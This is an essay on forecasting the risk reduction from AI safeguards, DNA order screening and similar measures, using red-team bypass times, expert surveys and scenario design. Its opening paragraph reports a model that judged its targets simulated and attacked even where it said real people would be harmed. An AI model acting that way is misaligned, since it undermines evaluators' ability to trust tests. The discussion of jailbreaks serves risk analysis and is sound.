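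A bad test result is easier to interpret than a good one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, with invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They therefore recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. So a failed test is a stronger reason to lower the top of the range for effectiveness than a passed test is to raise the bottom.

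### From a safeguard test to a risk estimate

Tests of safeguards against misuse measure how hard it is for people to get dangerous help from an AI system. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, explain how a developer could turn that difficulty into an estimate of expected harm. They consider novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. In their model, safeguards work by wasting these people's time, so that more of them give up before they succeed. The calculation has five steps:

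1. Experts write a set of requests that represent the help an attacker would need. A red team, whose members the developer pays to get past its safeguards, tries to obtain useful answers. The developer records how much time this takes and adds the time that an attacker would lose to account bans.
2. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist and how much damage a success would do.
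3. Experts estimate an attacker's chance of success after any given time, first without the AI assistant and then with an assistant that has no safeguards. Trials with novices in a laboratory can inform these estimates.
4. The developer adds the time from step 1. If an attacker would have a 2% chance after 10 weeks without safeguards, and getting past them takes another 10 weeks, the attacker reaches 2% only after 20 weeks.
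5. The developer averages the chance of success over all attackers, then multiplies it by the number of attempts and the damage per success.

In symbols, the last step is

**Expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

where a is the number of attempts per year, D the expected damage from a success, p(t) the chance of success after time t, and f(t) the distribution of the time that attackers spend. Step 4 sets p(t + E) with safeguards equal to p(t) without them, where E is the time spent on getting past the safeguards by that point.

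The effectiveness of safeguards can depend heavily on how patient attackers are. In an invented example, getting past the safeguards takes 10 weeks, and an assistant without safeguards would give an attacker a 2% chance of success after 10 weeks, 5% after 20, 8% after 30 and 10% after 40.

| Attacker gives up after | Chance without assistant | Chance with unprotected assistant | Chance with safeguards |
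|---|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 40 weeks | 4% | 10% | 8% |

The safeguards remove 60% of the risk if every attacker gives up after 20 weeks, but 20% if every attacker persists for 40 weeks. If half do each, the average chance falls from 7.5% to 5%, a reduction of a third. The red team's result is the same in all three cases, so even a perfect measurement of the 10 weeks would leave effectiveness anywhere between 20% and 60%.

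The answer also depends on which baseline risk the forecaster uses. If attackers were split evenly between the two kinds, the chance of success without any assistant would be 2.5%, so the unprotected assistant adds 5 percentage points and the safeguards remove half of that increase. A forecaster who applied this 50% reduction to a baseline risk that includes attacks without AI would overstate the benefit.

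Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes, for example, that the number of attempts is fixed, that the assistant affects the risk only through time, and that safeguards don't change which requests attackers make. They acknowledge that some assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, for instance by hiring a red team more skilled than the attackers. This makes sense for a developer who has to show that a product is safe, but for a forecaster, an estimate that is conservative at every step belongs near the bottom of the range for effectiveness.

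A safeguard can also stop working after testing, because far more people look for weaknesses once a product is public. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to reach the developer's limit because attackers needed time to exploit the failure. A developer who responded within a month could therefore keep the risk below the limit. The average effectiveness of a safeguard over five years depends partly on how quickly the developer repairs it.

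Developers can't repair an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In October 2026 AISI published tests of a safeguard that removes dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models. The safeguard was effective and did little damage to useful abilities, but fine-tuning, which is further training that users can do themselves, may undo it. A forecaster would need one effectiveness figure for the model as released and a lower one for the model after determined users have changed it.

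### Expert ratings

Many proposed measures, such as protection for whistleblowers, have no test of this kind, and the available evidence is expert opinion. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures and four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The experts stated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each kind of risk.

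Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had the most agreement, at 70% to 91% depending on the risk. Risk assessments before release had 70% to 86%, and filters on users' prompts and models' answers had 51% to 84%. These percentages count the experts who agreed, and don't measure how effective they expect each measure to be. If 90% of experts think that one measure removes 5% of a risk, and the rest think it does nothing, their average estimate is 4.5%. If half think that another measure removes 60% and half think it does nothing, the average is 30%. The first measure would get more agreement in the survey, although the experts expect the second to remove almost seven times as much risk on average.

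Uuk and colleagues also assumed that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and competent regulators would oversee it. A figure based on these assumptions would be closer to efficacy than to effectiveness. A forecaster cannot add up the ratings of several measures either, because incident reports, audits and risk assessments may all uncover the same problem.

Ratings are still useful for deciding which measures to study first, and experts' reasons for their ratings can suggest how a measure might work. To get a number for effectiveness, a researcher has to ask experts how large the risk would be with and without the measure.

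### Limits that need no estimate

Even with no evidence about effectiveness, a forecaster can calculate the largest possible benefit. In the running example, this is 1.5 percentage points. The lower limit is zero if the measure can't make things worse, or −0.375 points if it could increase the risk it covers by up to a quarter.

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to narrow such ranges without guessing the missing values. The forecaster uses the available data and, for everything else, calculates the result under the worst and the best possible values. Suppose tests cover the causes of 60% of the risk where the measure is in force, and the measure removes half of that part in the tests. The other 40% is untested. The measure's overall effectiveness is 30% if it does nothing about the untested part and 70% if it removes all of it. The benefit is then between 0.45 and 1.05 points,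 provided that the test results carry over to real use.

Manski's method also shows that comparing places with and without a measure establishes little by itself. In the earlier example of alarming and calm worlds, governments adopt the measure in half of all worlds, and the risk is 2.55% where they do and 1.6% where they don't. We don't know what the risk would have been in each group after the opposite decision. The table gives the possible benefit of adopting the measure everywhere instead of nowhere.

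| Assumptions | Possible benefit (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −50.5 to 49.5 |
| The measure never increases the risk | 0 to 49.5 |
| In addition, the average risk without the measure is at most 5% in each group | 0 to 2.03 |

The true benefit in that example is 0.625 points. Without assumptions, a range of this kind is always 100 points wide and always includes zero. Most of the narrowing here comes from the 5% cap, which is an assumption about baseline risk. A forecaster may find that assumption easier to defend than a guess about effectiveness.

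Health economists use a related calculation, the headroom method, to judge a medical device before anyone has built it. They assume the device works perfectly, estimate how much it would improve patients' health, and multiply this by the amount a health service will pay for each unit of improvement. The result, the headroom, is the most the device could be worth. If the device is bound to cost more than the headroom, its developers can stop without running a trial.

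If the harm in the running example would cost $100 billion, removing 1.5 percentage points of risk is worth $1.5 billion over the five years. A measure that costs $2 billion fails the test however well it works. One that costs $300 million passes, which shows only that it might be worthwhile. Before rejecting a measure, the forecaster should repeat the calculation with the highest credible baseline risk. At 4%, the maximum benefit is $3 billion, so the $2 billion measure passes.

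The same limit helps when choosing which measure to study. A perfect measure with 10% coverage would remove 0.2 points of risk in the example. A measure with 75% coverage does as well if its effectiveness is only 13%.

Ranges can also be too coarse. For risks with little or no history, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. Such bands are sensible for baseline risk, but they would hide most benefits. In the central branch of the running example, the measure lowers the risk from 2% to 1.4%, and both figures fall in the band from 1% to 10%. The forecaster should therefore give effectiveness a separate range.

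### When benefit is not proportional to coverage

All these calculations assume that doubling coverage doubles the benefit. That assumption can fail when people who mean harm can go elsewhere. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can check whether a sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it. In IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio estimate that about 80% of these companies must screen their orders before the risk falls meaningfully.

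The estimate comes partly from a model of one attacker's progress. Fear of the police may stop the attacker from ordering at all. Otherwise the attacker chooses a company and gets the DNA if the company doesn't screen or its screening fails. A company that catches the order may report the attacker, who may then give up, face arrest or try another company. In the model, raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% brings almost no gain, but the gains are rapid once coverage passes 50% to 60%.

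A simpler version with invented numbers produces a similar pattern. Suppose attackers choose companies at random, companies that screen catch 90% of dangerous orders, and an attacker who is caught gives up one time in five. If a share c of companies screen, an attacker's chance of eventually getting the DNA is (1 − 0.9c) ÷ (1 − 0.72c).

| Companies that screen | Risk removed | Risk removed if benefit were proportional |
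|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 6% |
| 20% | 4% | 13% |
| 50% | 14% | 32% |
| 80% | 34% | 51% |
| 100% | 64% | 64% |

If the running example worked like this, a measure in place at 75% of companies would reduce the risk by 0.59 percentage points. Multiplying 75% by the measure's 64% effectiveness at full coverage would lead to an estimate of 0.96 points.

What attackers know can matter even more than how many companies screen. If attackers can tell which companies don't screen, screening at 80% of companies achieves nothing against them, which is why IFP warns against publishing lists of those that do. Secrecy can also make low coverage effective. When American cities introduced LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let the police trace stolen cars, car theft fell sharply even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars to avoid.

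The shape of this curve affects which laws are worth passing. By IFP's count, 25% of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in the United States, 33% in China and 11% in the European Union. If only American and European companies screened, coverage would be 36%, which would remove about 9% of the risk in the simple version above. Adding China would raise coverage to 69% and the risk reduction to about 25%. IFP calls 80% "more of a target than a threshold", and 75% would still be much better than 30%. There is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so the curve is based on assumptions about how attackers would behave.

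## Asking experts for the risk with and without safeguards

No test follows the whole path from a chatbot's answer to an epidemic, so any estimate of how much biological safeguards help has to rely on people's judgement. The closest thing to a template is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. It asked them to estimate the same risk under different assumptions about AI and safeguards, so a reader can subtract one answer from another to estimate the safeguards' benefit.

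### The questions and the answers

Respondents estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated it under 13 hypothetical conditions about what large language models could do in early 2026. In one condition, a model matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

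For the questions about safeguards, respondents supposed that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus. They then considered two measures:

- **Model safeguards.** AI companies have to keep the weights of their most capable models private and protect the models against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into giving answers it should refuse.
- **Screening.** The major economies require companies that make DNA and other nucleic acids to order to check their customers and the orders.

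| Condition | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None stated | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with model safeguards and screening | 0.4% |

The two measures together also brought the risk close to 0.3% in the milder case, where AI helps 10% of non-experts. The institute's memo describes the generalists' answers to the capability questions as similar but doesn't give their medians.

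### The benefit that the medians imply

The last two rows differ only in the safeguards, so the safeguards' implied benefit is 0.85 percentage points, or 68% of the 1.25%. The baseline risk in the benefit formula is the 1.25%, the risk in the same circumstances without the measures, not the 0.3% that the institute calls its baseline. The 68% is therefore coverage multiplied by effectiveness. Equivalently, AI raises the risk by 0.95 points, from 0.3% to 1.25%, and the safeguards remove 89% of that increase.

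The 89% is harder to defend than the 68%, because it also assumes that 0.3% is the risk without dangerous AI and that the safeguards don't reduce this part of the risk. But the 0.3% is what respondents forecast for 2028 under the conditions they expected, which included some chance that AI would be dangerous by then. Screening would also stop some people who don't use AI. If the risk without dangerous AI were 0.3% and screening halved it, then 0.15 points of the 0.85-point reduction would have nothing to do with AI, and the safeguards would remove 74% of the risk that AI adds.

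Both percentages come from subtracting one median from another, and the result may not be the benefit that a typical expert expects. The institute's memo credits "the median expert" with the rise to 1.25% and the fall to 0.4%, as if one person had given both answers. An example with three invented experts shows how subtracting medians can mislead.

| Expert | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Benefit (percentage points) | Share of risk removed |
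|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1 | 20% |
| B | 1.25% | 1.2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| C | 5% | 0.2% | 4.8 | 96% |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.1 | 20% |

The medians are the same as in the real study and differ by 0.85 points, but two of the three experts expect a benefit of 0.1 points or less. The median without safeguards is B's answer, and the median with them is A's. Other sets of answers with the same two medians would give a median benefit above 0.85 points. To find out what the typical expert expects, the institute would have to calculate the benefit each expert expects and then take the median of those benefits.

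The medians also don't show how far people disagree. The institute's charts show a 95% confidence interval around each median, which indicates how much the median might change with another sample of similar experts, not how widely individual answers vary. In a later survey for the institute, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about almost the same outcome. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less, and a quarter gave 1% or more. Even if they all agreed that safeguards would remove 68% of the risk, someone at 0.005% would expect a benefit of 0.0034 percentage points and someone at 1% would expect 0.68, 200 times as much. In the running example, the whole spread in benefit came from effectiveness, but here the disagreement about baseline risk could easily matter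 more.

### What respondents had to assume about the safeguards

As the institute describes the question, respondents were to assume that governments and companies had adopted the measures, but still had to judge whether companies would comply, how soon somebody would find a new jailbreak, and how often a false identity would get past a customer check. On this reading, the 68% is the experts' own estimate of how well the measures work. But "jailbreaking safeguards" could also mean safeguards that do prevent jailbreaks, and a respondent who read it that way would have assumed that the safeguards work instead of estimating how well they do. Anyone repeating the survey could avoid this ambiguity by stating how well the safeguards perform in tests, for instance that a skilled tester needs 40 hours to get past them, or could ask respondents afterwards what share of attempts they had imagined the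 safeguards would stop.

The 1.25% also needs a definition. AI companies already train their models to refuse some requests, and some DNA companies already screen. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* calls for a law requiring screening, but also notes that executive orders from Joe Biden and Donald Trump made US federal funding conditional on buying from companies that screen. A respondent who assumed these partial measures would continue was estimating the benefit of strengthening them, while one who imagined no safeguards at all was estimating a larger benefit.

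A more awkward problem is that, under the condition, AI has already enabled half of non-experts to make the virus. Model safeguards work by preventing AI from helping people. If respondents took the condition literally, these people could make the virus whatever the companies did, so model safeguards could prevent little. The answers would then leave out part of the benefit, as they would if a question about a law's effect fixed the number of incidents after the law was in force. If respondents took the condition to describe what the model could do with its safeguards switched off, there is no problem. A clearer version would specify that half of non-experts had succeeded in a trial with an unprotected model.

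The date of the condition is also slightly unclear. In the memo's chart, AI achieves the results in the first quarter of 2026, while in the chart in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, somebody performs the evaluation then. An evaluation can reveal an ability that people have already been able to misuse for a year, and in that case attackers would have had longer to prepare by 2028.

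The model safeguards include closed weights, but the memo's list of key findings mentions only anti-jailbreaking measures and screening. Readers could therefore wrongly assume that the 68% applies to a country that has those two measures but allows open weights. Open-weight models offer a way around jailbreak protection. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models are four months behind the best closed ones. With that lag, an ability that a closed model showed in early 2026 would be available for download by that summer, well before 2028. Even a law that keeps frontier models closed might not prevent this, since a model four months behind may no longer count as a frontier model.

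The written summaries of the study give only a combined number for model safeguards and screening, so they don't show how much each contributes. If an attacker has to get past both and the two measures work independently, the share of the risk that remains with both is the product of the shares that would remain with each alone. All the rows below are consistent with the required product of 32%.

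| Risk removed by model safeguards alone | Risk removed by screening alone |
|---|---|
| 0% | 68% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 43% | 43% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 68% | 0% |

In the scenario with a 1.25% risk, a legislature considering only a screening law could therefore conclude that its benefit is between zero and 0.85 percentage points. This range assumes that neither measure does harm. The measures may also depend on each other. Screening would achieve less alone than in combination if an unprotected model could help a customer get around the checks.

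The straightforward solution is to ask experts for the risk in four cases: with neither measure, with model safeguards only, with screening only, and with both. A fifth case, with both measures but open weights allowed, would show how much of the reduction in risk depends on closed models. Asking about all five cases under each of the 13 capability conditions would take 65 questions, so a survey would have to choose one or two conditions, as the institute did.

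### A condition that AI had already met

According to TIME, the institute ran the survey between December 2024 and February 2025. Most experts expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and most participants thought AI would not match the top team on the virology test until after 2030. The institute's overview, *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, says the superforecasters also underestimated AI progress.

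In April 2025 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, working with the institute, found that OpenAI's model o3 already matched the top team. The participants hadn't known SecureBio was running such tests. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access correctly answered an average of 22.1% of the questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% on the test. The institute thinks AI had probably also met another of the conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

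This affects the 0.3% far more than the conditional forecasts. A consistent forecaster's overall estimate is an average:

**Overall risk = p × risk with the capability + (1 − p) × risk without it**

Here p is the probability that AI has the capability. If the overall risk is 0.3% and the risk given the capability is 1.5%, p can be at most 20%, because the risk without the capability can't be negative. If p is 10%, the risk without the capability is about 0.17%. The low overall estimate therefore depended on the belief that AI was unlikely to do so well on the test so soon. Once p is 100%, the same forecaster should estimate the overall risk at 1.5%, unless something else has changed their mind.

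A mistake about the date of one capability can also change the projected benefit of the safeguards fivefold, even if nobody has learned anything new about them. If the safeguards remove 68% of the risk, they lower it by 0.2 percentage points when it is 0.3% and by 1.02 points when it is 1.5%. Asking for conditional forecasts reduces this error because the 1.25% and 0.4% forecasts are both conditional on a capability, so they don't depend on when respondents expected it.

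There are still reasons not to replace 0.3% with 1.5% automatically. The institute asked about safeguards only under the influenza conditions, and a model can answer written questions well without enabling half of non-experts to do the laboratory work. Once AI passes a test, forecasters may also decide that the test was a poorer sign of danger than they had thought. The 77 forecasters in the later survey gave their median of 0.3% after o3's result was public, and lowered it slightly after a trial in which AI gave novices no significant help in the laboratory. They weren't the same people as in the original survey, so this doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent. The institute told TIME that it planned to ask the original experts again.

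The missed date is also a modest reason to doubt the experts' view of model safeguards. How long a safeguard lasts depends partly on how fast AI improves, and these experts' forecast of AI progress was off by more than five years.

### How to repeat the exercise

The institute's experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of an engineering biology consortium, people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at think tanks. Twenty-seven of the 46 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. This group is well placed to judge how hard it is to make a virus, but the effectiveness of the safeguards also depends on jailbreaks, how DNA companies handle suspicious orders, and enforcement. A new survey should therefore add people who test AI safeguards and people who run DNA order screening.

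People who attend workshops about a danger probably worry about it more than colleagues who stay away. The institute suspected something similar in its 2022 tournament, having recruited some experts through groups concerned with existential risk. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that the tournament's biorisk experts generally gave higher probabilities of catastrophe than the superforecasters did. For natural pathogens, however, their median was slightly lower, at 0.85% against 1%. Experts aren't always more worried about AI either. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Organisers should publish the two groups' answers separately, since a pooled median would depend on how many of each they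 recruited.

An expert who has just estimated the risk at 0.3% for the world as it is may anchor on that number when asked about a world with safeguards. This could partly explain why the 0.3% and 0.4% estimates are so close. Organisers can test for this by asking a random half of the respondents about the world with safeguards first.

Putting each question to a different group would remove this influence but require far more people. If opinions varied as widely as they did among Parry and colleagues' forecasters, chance alone would make the typical answers of two random groups of 23 differ by a factor of three or more about a third of the time. The effect of the safeguards in the study is also a factor of about three.

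Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the study, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. When the institute asked members of the public about human extinction, the median was 5% with one version of the question and 1 in 15 million with another. The versions differed in the example probabilities they showed and in whether they asked for odds. Experts' answers may depend less on the wording, but it makes sense to ask them for both a percentage and a "1 in N" figure, and to send back any pair that doesn't match.

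Experts can also be asked about parts of the risk, which are easier to think about than the whole. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, asked six experts and five superforecasters for their overall judgement and for the parameters of a risk model, such as how many people would be capable of an attack and what share of them would try in a given year. Their median for an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a very small group rose from 0.1% a year (90% range 0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) if AI could coach people in both laboratory work and planning. Righetti states that the higher risk applies "absent further mitigations", which makes the comparison case clearer than it is for the institute's 1.25%. Asking for separate parameters also shows where respondents think a safeguard would act.

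Asking experts to write down their reasons is the best way to discover that two of them have read a condition differently. On this subject, written reasons can also spread dangerous ideas, so the 2022 tournament left them out of its questions on catastrophic pathogens. A survey about safeguards can avoid most of the danger by asking about the measures instead of the attacks. For example, it could ask whether poor compliance, new jailbreaks or a shift to foreign suppliers would weaken the measures most.

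**Consistency checks.** A survey form can apply these checks while people are still answering:

1. The overall forecast should lie between the forecasts with and without the capability, and should match the average of the two weighted by p.
2. The risk should be at least as high when AI helps 50% of non-experts as when it helps 10%.
3. The risk with both safeguards should be no higher than with either alone, unless the respondent explains how one could make the other worse.

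When a respondent's answers are inconsistent, the respondent should correct them, because the organiser can't tell which number is wrong. A second round, in which people see each other's forecasts, can also expose misreadings. In Parry and colleagues' survey, opinions moved noticeably closer together after respondents saw such feedback and learned the trial result. People can also converge because they are copying others, so organisers should keep and publish the first-round answers.

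A report can combine experts' forecasts with the arithmetic mean or the geometric mean, which multiplies n forecasts and takes the nth root. The geometric mean reduces the influence of a single very high answer. The choice hardly matters when people roughly agree. For example, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) published forecasts of 30%, 20%, 20% and 15% alongside their geometric mean, 21%, and the arithmetic mean of those four is also 21%. But if 45 experts say 0.3% and one says 10%, the arithmetic mean is 0.51% and the geometric mean is 0.32%.

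The three invented experts from earlier give these results:

| Method | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medians | 1.25% | 0.4% | 68% |
| Arithmetic means | 2.25% | 0.6% | 73% |
| Geometric means | 1.46% | 0.46% | 69% |
| Median of the experts' own shares | | | 20% |

The difference between the two arithmetic means equals the average benefit, here 1.65 points. This makes the arithmetic mean suitable for comparing benefits with costs, but almost all of the 1.65 points comes from expert C. The ratio of the two geometric means equals the geometric mean of the experts' individual ratios, so it gives a proper average of the share of risk that remains. The geometric mean fails if anyone answers 0%, because the whole average is then zero. Only the last row shows that a typical member of this group expects the safeguards to do little. The safest course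 is to calculate each expert's benefit and share of risk removed, publish them all without names, and report the mean and median of each.

Organisers can also ask each person for a range. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* asked experts for the smallest, most likely and largest values of a quantity, turned each expert's three values into a probability distribution, and averaged the distributions with equal weights. This method is called a linear pool. If one expert were sure that a safeguard removes 10% to 20% of the risk and another were sure that it removes 70% to 80%, the pool would keep both ranges. Averaging their central values would give 45%, which is outside both ranges.

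## Choosing the optimistic and pessimistic branches

Tests and expert surveys usually leave a forecaster with a wide range of plausible values for a measure's effectiveness. To turn that range into branches, the forecaster has to decide how many branches to have, which quantities differ between them, how extreme the values are, and whether to give each branch a probability.

Epidemic modellers have the most developed practice for choosing these branches. Since December 2020, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub has run 19 rounds in which several teams project hospital admissions and deaths under shared assumptions. Jung and colleagues' two-year vaccine projections came from the 17th round. In most rounds, the organisers chose two factors, set two levels for each, and asked the teams to project all four combinations. The two levels were usually meant to fall on either side of the true value,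 according to *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023).

### Which uncertainties become axes

A factor that differs between branches is called an axis. One axis in the Hub's ninth round was a decision, whether the United States would vaccinate children aged 5 to 11. The other was an uncertainty, whether a variant 50% more transmissible than the existing ones would emerge in November 2021. Borchering, Mullany and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of SARS-CoV-2 vaccination of children ages 5–11 years*, combined the projections of nine teams:

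| Effect of vaccinating children, all ages | No new variant | New variant |
|---|---|---|
| Cases prevented | 430,000 | 860,000 |
| Fall in cases | 7.2% | 10.1% |
| Hospital admissions prevented | 47,000 | 93,000 |

The teams assumed the vaccine would work equally well against the new variant. The projected benefit still doubled, partly because there were more cases to prevent.

The scenarios in that round did not vary effectiveness or uptake. Each team chose its own figure for effectiveness against symptomatic illness, between 60% and 95%, and all assumed that more than half of children would get vaccinated, but only 26% did. Someone who copied this design to forecast the benefits of AI safety measures would not vary the most important quantity across scenarios.

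Runge and colleagues advise designers to decide the purpose of the scenarios first, and they list six possible purposes. One is to compare interventions. Four involve only uncertainties: finding out which ones matter most, showing people what may be coming, exploring extremes, and building a forecast. The sixth, which they consider the most important for decisions, is to cross an intervention with an uncertainty and see whether the best choice changes. Six of the Hub's first 17 rounds had this design, and in all six the preferred intervention was the same at both levels of the uncertainty. That is reassuring, but Runge and colleagues wonder whether the Hub picked the uncertainties most relevant to the decisions.

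A forecast of benefit needs the sixth design, with the measure present or absent on one axis and its effectiveness on another. To choose any further axes, Runge and colleagues suggest expert judgement or a rough sensitivity analysis on a simple model, and the benefit formula can serve as that model. Because the formula only multiplies, each factor's influence is its highest plausible value divided by its lowest. Suppose that baseline risk could be from 1% to 4%, coverage from 60% to 90%, and effectiveness from 10% to 80%. The benefit then varies by a factor of 4 with baseline risk, 1.5 with coverage and 8 with effectiveness. Baseline risk should therefore also be an axis, and coverage can stay at 75% in every branch.

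### How extreme the values should be

For most purposes, Runge and colleagues suggest taking the two ends of an interval that has an 80% to 95% chance of containing the true value. Designers who want to explore extremes would need values further out. Where no such interval exists, they can use surveys, published research or expert opinion. In the Hub's seventh round, described in *Projected resurgence of COVID-19 in the United States in July—December 2021*, the organisers used surveys of vaccine hesitancy to set final vaccination coverage at 70% or 80%. Actual coverage exceeded both, so a range taken from data can also be too narrow.

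The forecaster should state what the ends of the range represent. In the running example, 10% and 80% could be the 10th and 90th percentiles of the experts' pooled distribution for effectiveness. Under that distribution, the measure has a one-in-ten chance of doing worse than the pessimistic branch and the same chance of doing better than the optimistic one. The ends could instead be outer limits, such as a measure that eliminates the risk it covers and one that raises that risk by a quarter. A reader who mistakes percentiles for limits will think the measure can't do worse than the pessimistic branch.

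Setting several factors to their pessimistic values at once makes a branch much more extreme than it looks. If baseline risk, coverage and effectiveness are independent, equally uncertain, and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, then setting all three at their 10th percentiles puts the benefit at about the 1st percentile. Setting two of them there, with only those two uncertain, puts it between the 3rd and 4th percentiles. A forecaster who wants a 10th-percentile benefit has to use less extreme values for each factor or calculate the distribution of the benefit directly.

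To find a measure's benefit, a forecaster has to compare the risk with and without it in the same branch. The gap between the best and worst branches can overstate the benefit, because other conditions may differ too. The Hub's 18th round crossed three vaccine policies with two rates at which the virus evolves away from immunity. Loo, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025*, projected 931,000 hospital admissions in the worst case (fast evolution and no vaccine recommendation) and 550,000 in the best (slow evolution and vaccines recommended for everyone). The gap is 381,000, but the universal recommendation would prevent only 104,000 admissions with fast evolution and a similar number with slow evolution. Most of the gap comes from the difference in how fast the virus evolves.

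### How many branches to build

Each new axis multiplies the number of branches. Three axes with two levels each produce 8 branches, and five produce 32. Even with simple designs, the Hub took between 3 and 86 days to settle each round's scenarios, with a median of about a month.

The Hub sometimes reduced the number of branches by bundling factors. Its second round covered distancing orders, mask orders and vaccine supply. An optimistic and a pessimistic choice for each would have made eight combinations, but the organisers kept only two, one with all the optimistic choices and one with all the pessimistic ones. The drawback of bundling is that nobody can tell how much each factor contributes, which is also true of the biological-risk survey's combined question about model safeguards and DNA screening.

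Two levels are enough for a factor with a linear effect, such as effectiveness in the benefit formula, because readers can work out the values in between. Coverage may have a nonlinear effect, in which case it needs at least one level in the middle. In the earlier simple model of DNA screening, screening at 10% of companies removed 2% of the risk and screening at 80% removed 34%. A straight line between those points suggests that screening at half of the companies would remove about 20%, but in the model it removes 14%.

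### Crossing effectiveness with the pace of progress

For AI, the most useful second axis is often how fast AI improves, because that changes the baseline risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines slow progress as AI being only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and rapid progress as AI being able to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

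The table applies the running example's coverage of 75% to those two figures.

| Effectiveness | Benefit, slow world (points) | Benefit, rapid world (points) | Remaining risk, slow world | Remaining risk, rapid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.075 | 0.375 | 0.925% | 4.625% |
| 40% | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 3 | 0.4% | 2% |

The same effectiveness produces five times the benefit in the rapid world. "Optimistic" is also ambiguous, because the branch with the largest benefit, 3 points, is twice as dangerous even with the measure as the slow world is without it. Labels such as "rapid progress, 80% effective" avoid the confusion.

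The factor of five applies only to this harm and to long periods. By 2100 the two figures are 2% and 10%, but by 2030 they are 0.08% and 1%, a factor of 12.5. For losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2031, the median forecasts are $46 billion and $70 billion, a factor of only 1.5. The catastrophe figures also don't measure the risk without safeguards, since the experts presumably allowed for the safeguards they expected.

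The two worlds may not cover the whole range. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that even the panel's slow scenario described something close to artificial general intelligence, so respondents had no truly slow option. This objection is weaker after another year of fast progress, and the upper end of the range now deserves at least as much attention as the lower end.

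A measure is also unlikely to be equally effective in both worlds. The institute's forecasters expected rapid progress to leave society less time to adapt, which would presumably make safeguards go out of date sooner. If the measure removed 40% of the risk it covers in the slow world and only 8% in the rapid one, the benefit would be 0.3 points in both. Similarly, in Loo and colleagues' projections, fast viral evolution put more people in hospital but also weakened the vaccine, so the universal recommendation cut admissions by 11% instead of 15% and prevented about the same number. A measure is worth more in the dangerous world only if the risk rises by a larger factor than the effectiveness falls.

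A forecast can't treat pace as fixed if the measure changes it. A law that limits computing power for AI training might work mainly by making the rapid world less likely. If it moved 10 percentage points of probability from the rapid world to the slow one, it would lower the risk by 0.4 points (0.1 times the 4-point difference in risk between the two worlds), even if it made neither world safer. This assumes that pace causes that whole difference, which the experts' answers don't establish.

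### Why the pessimistic branch may have to fall below zero

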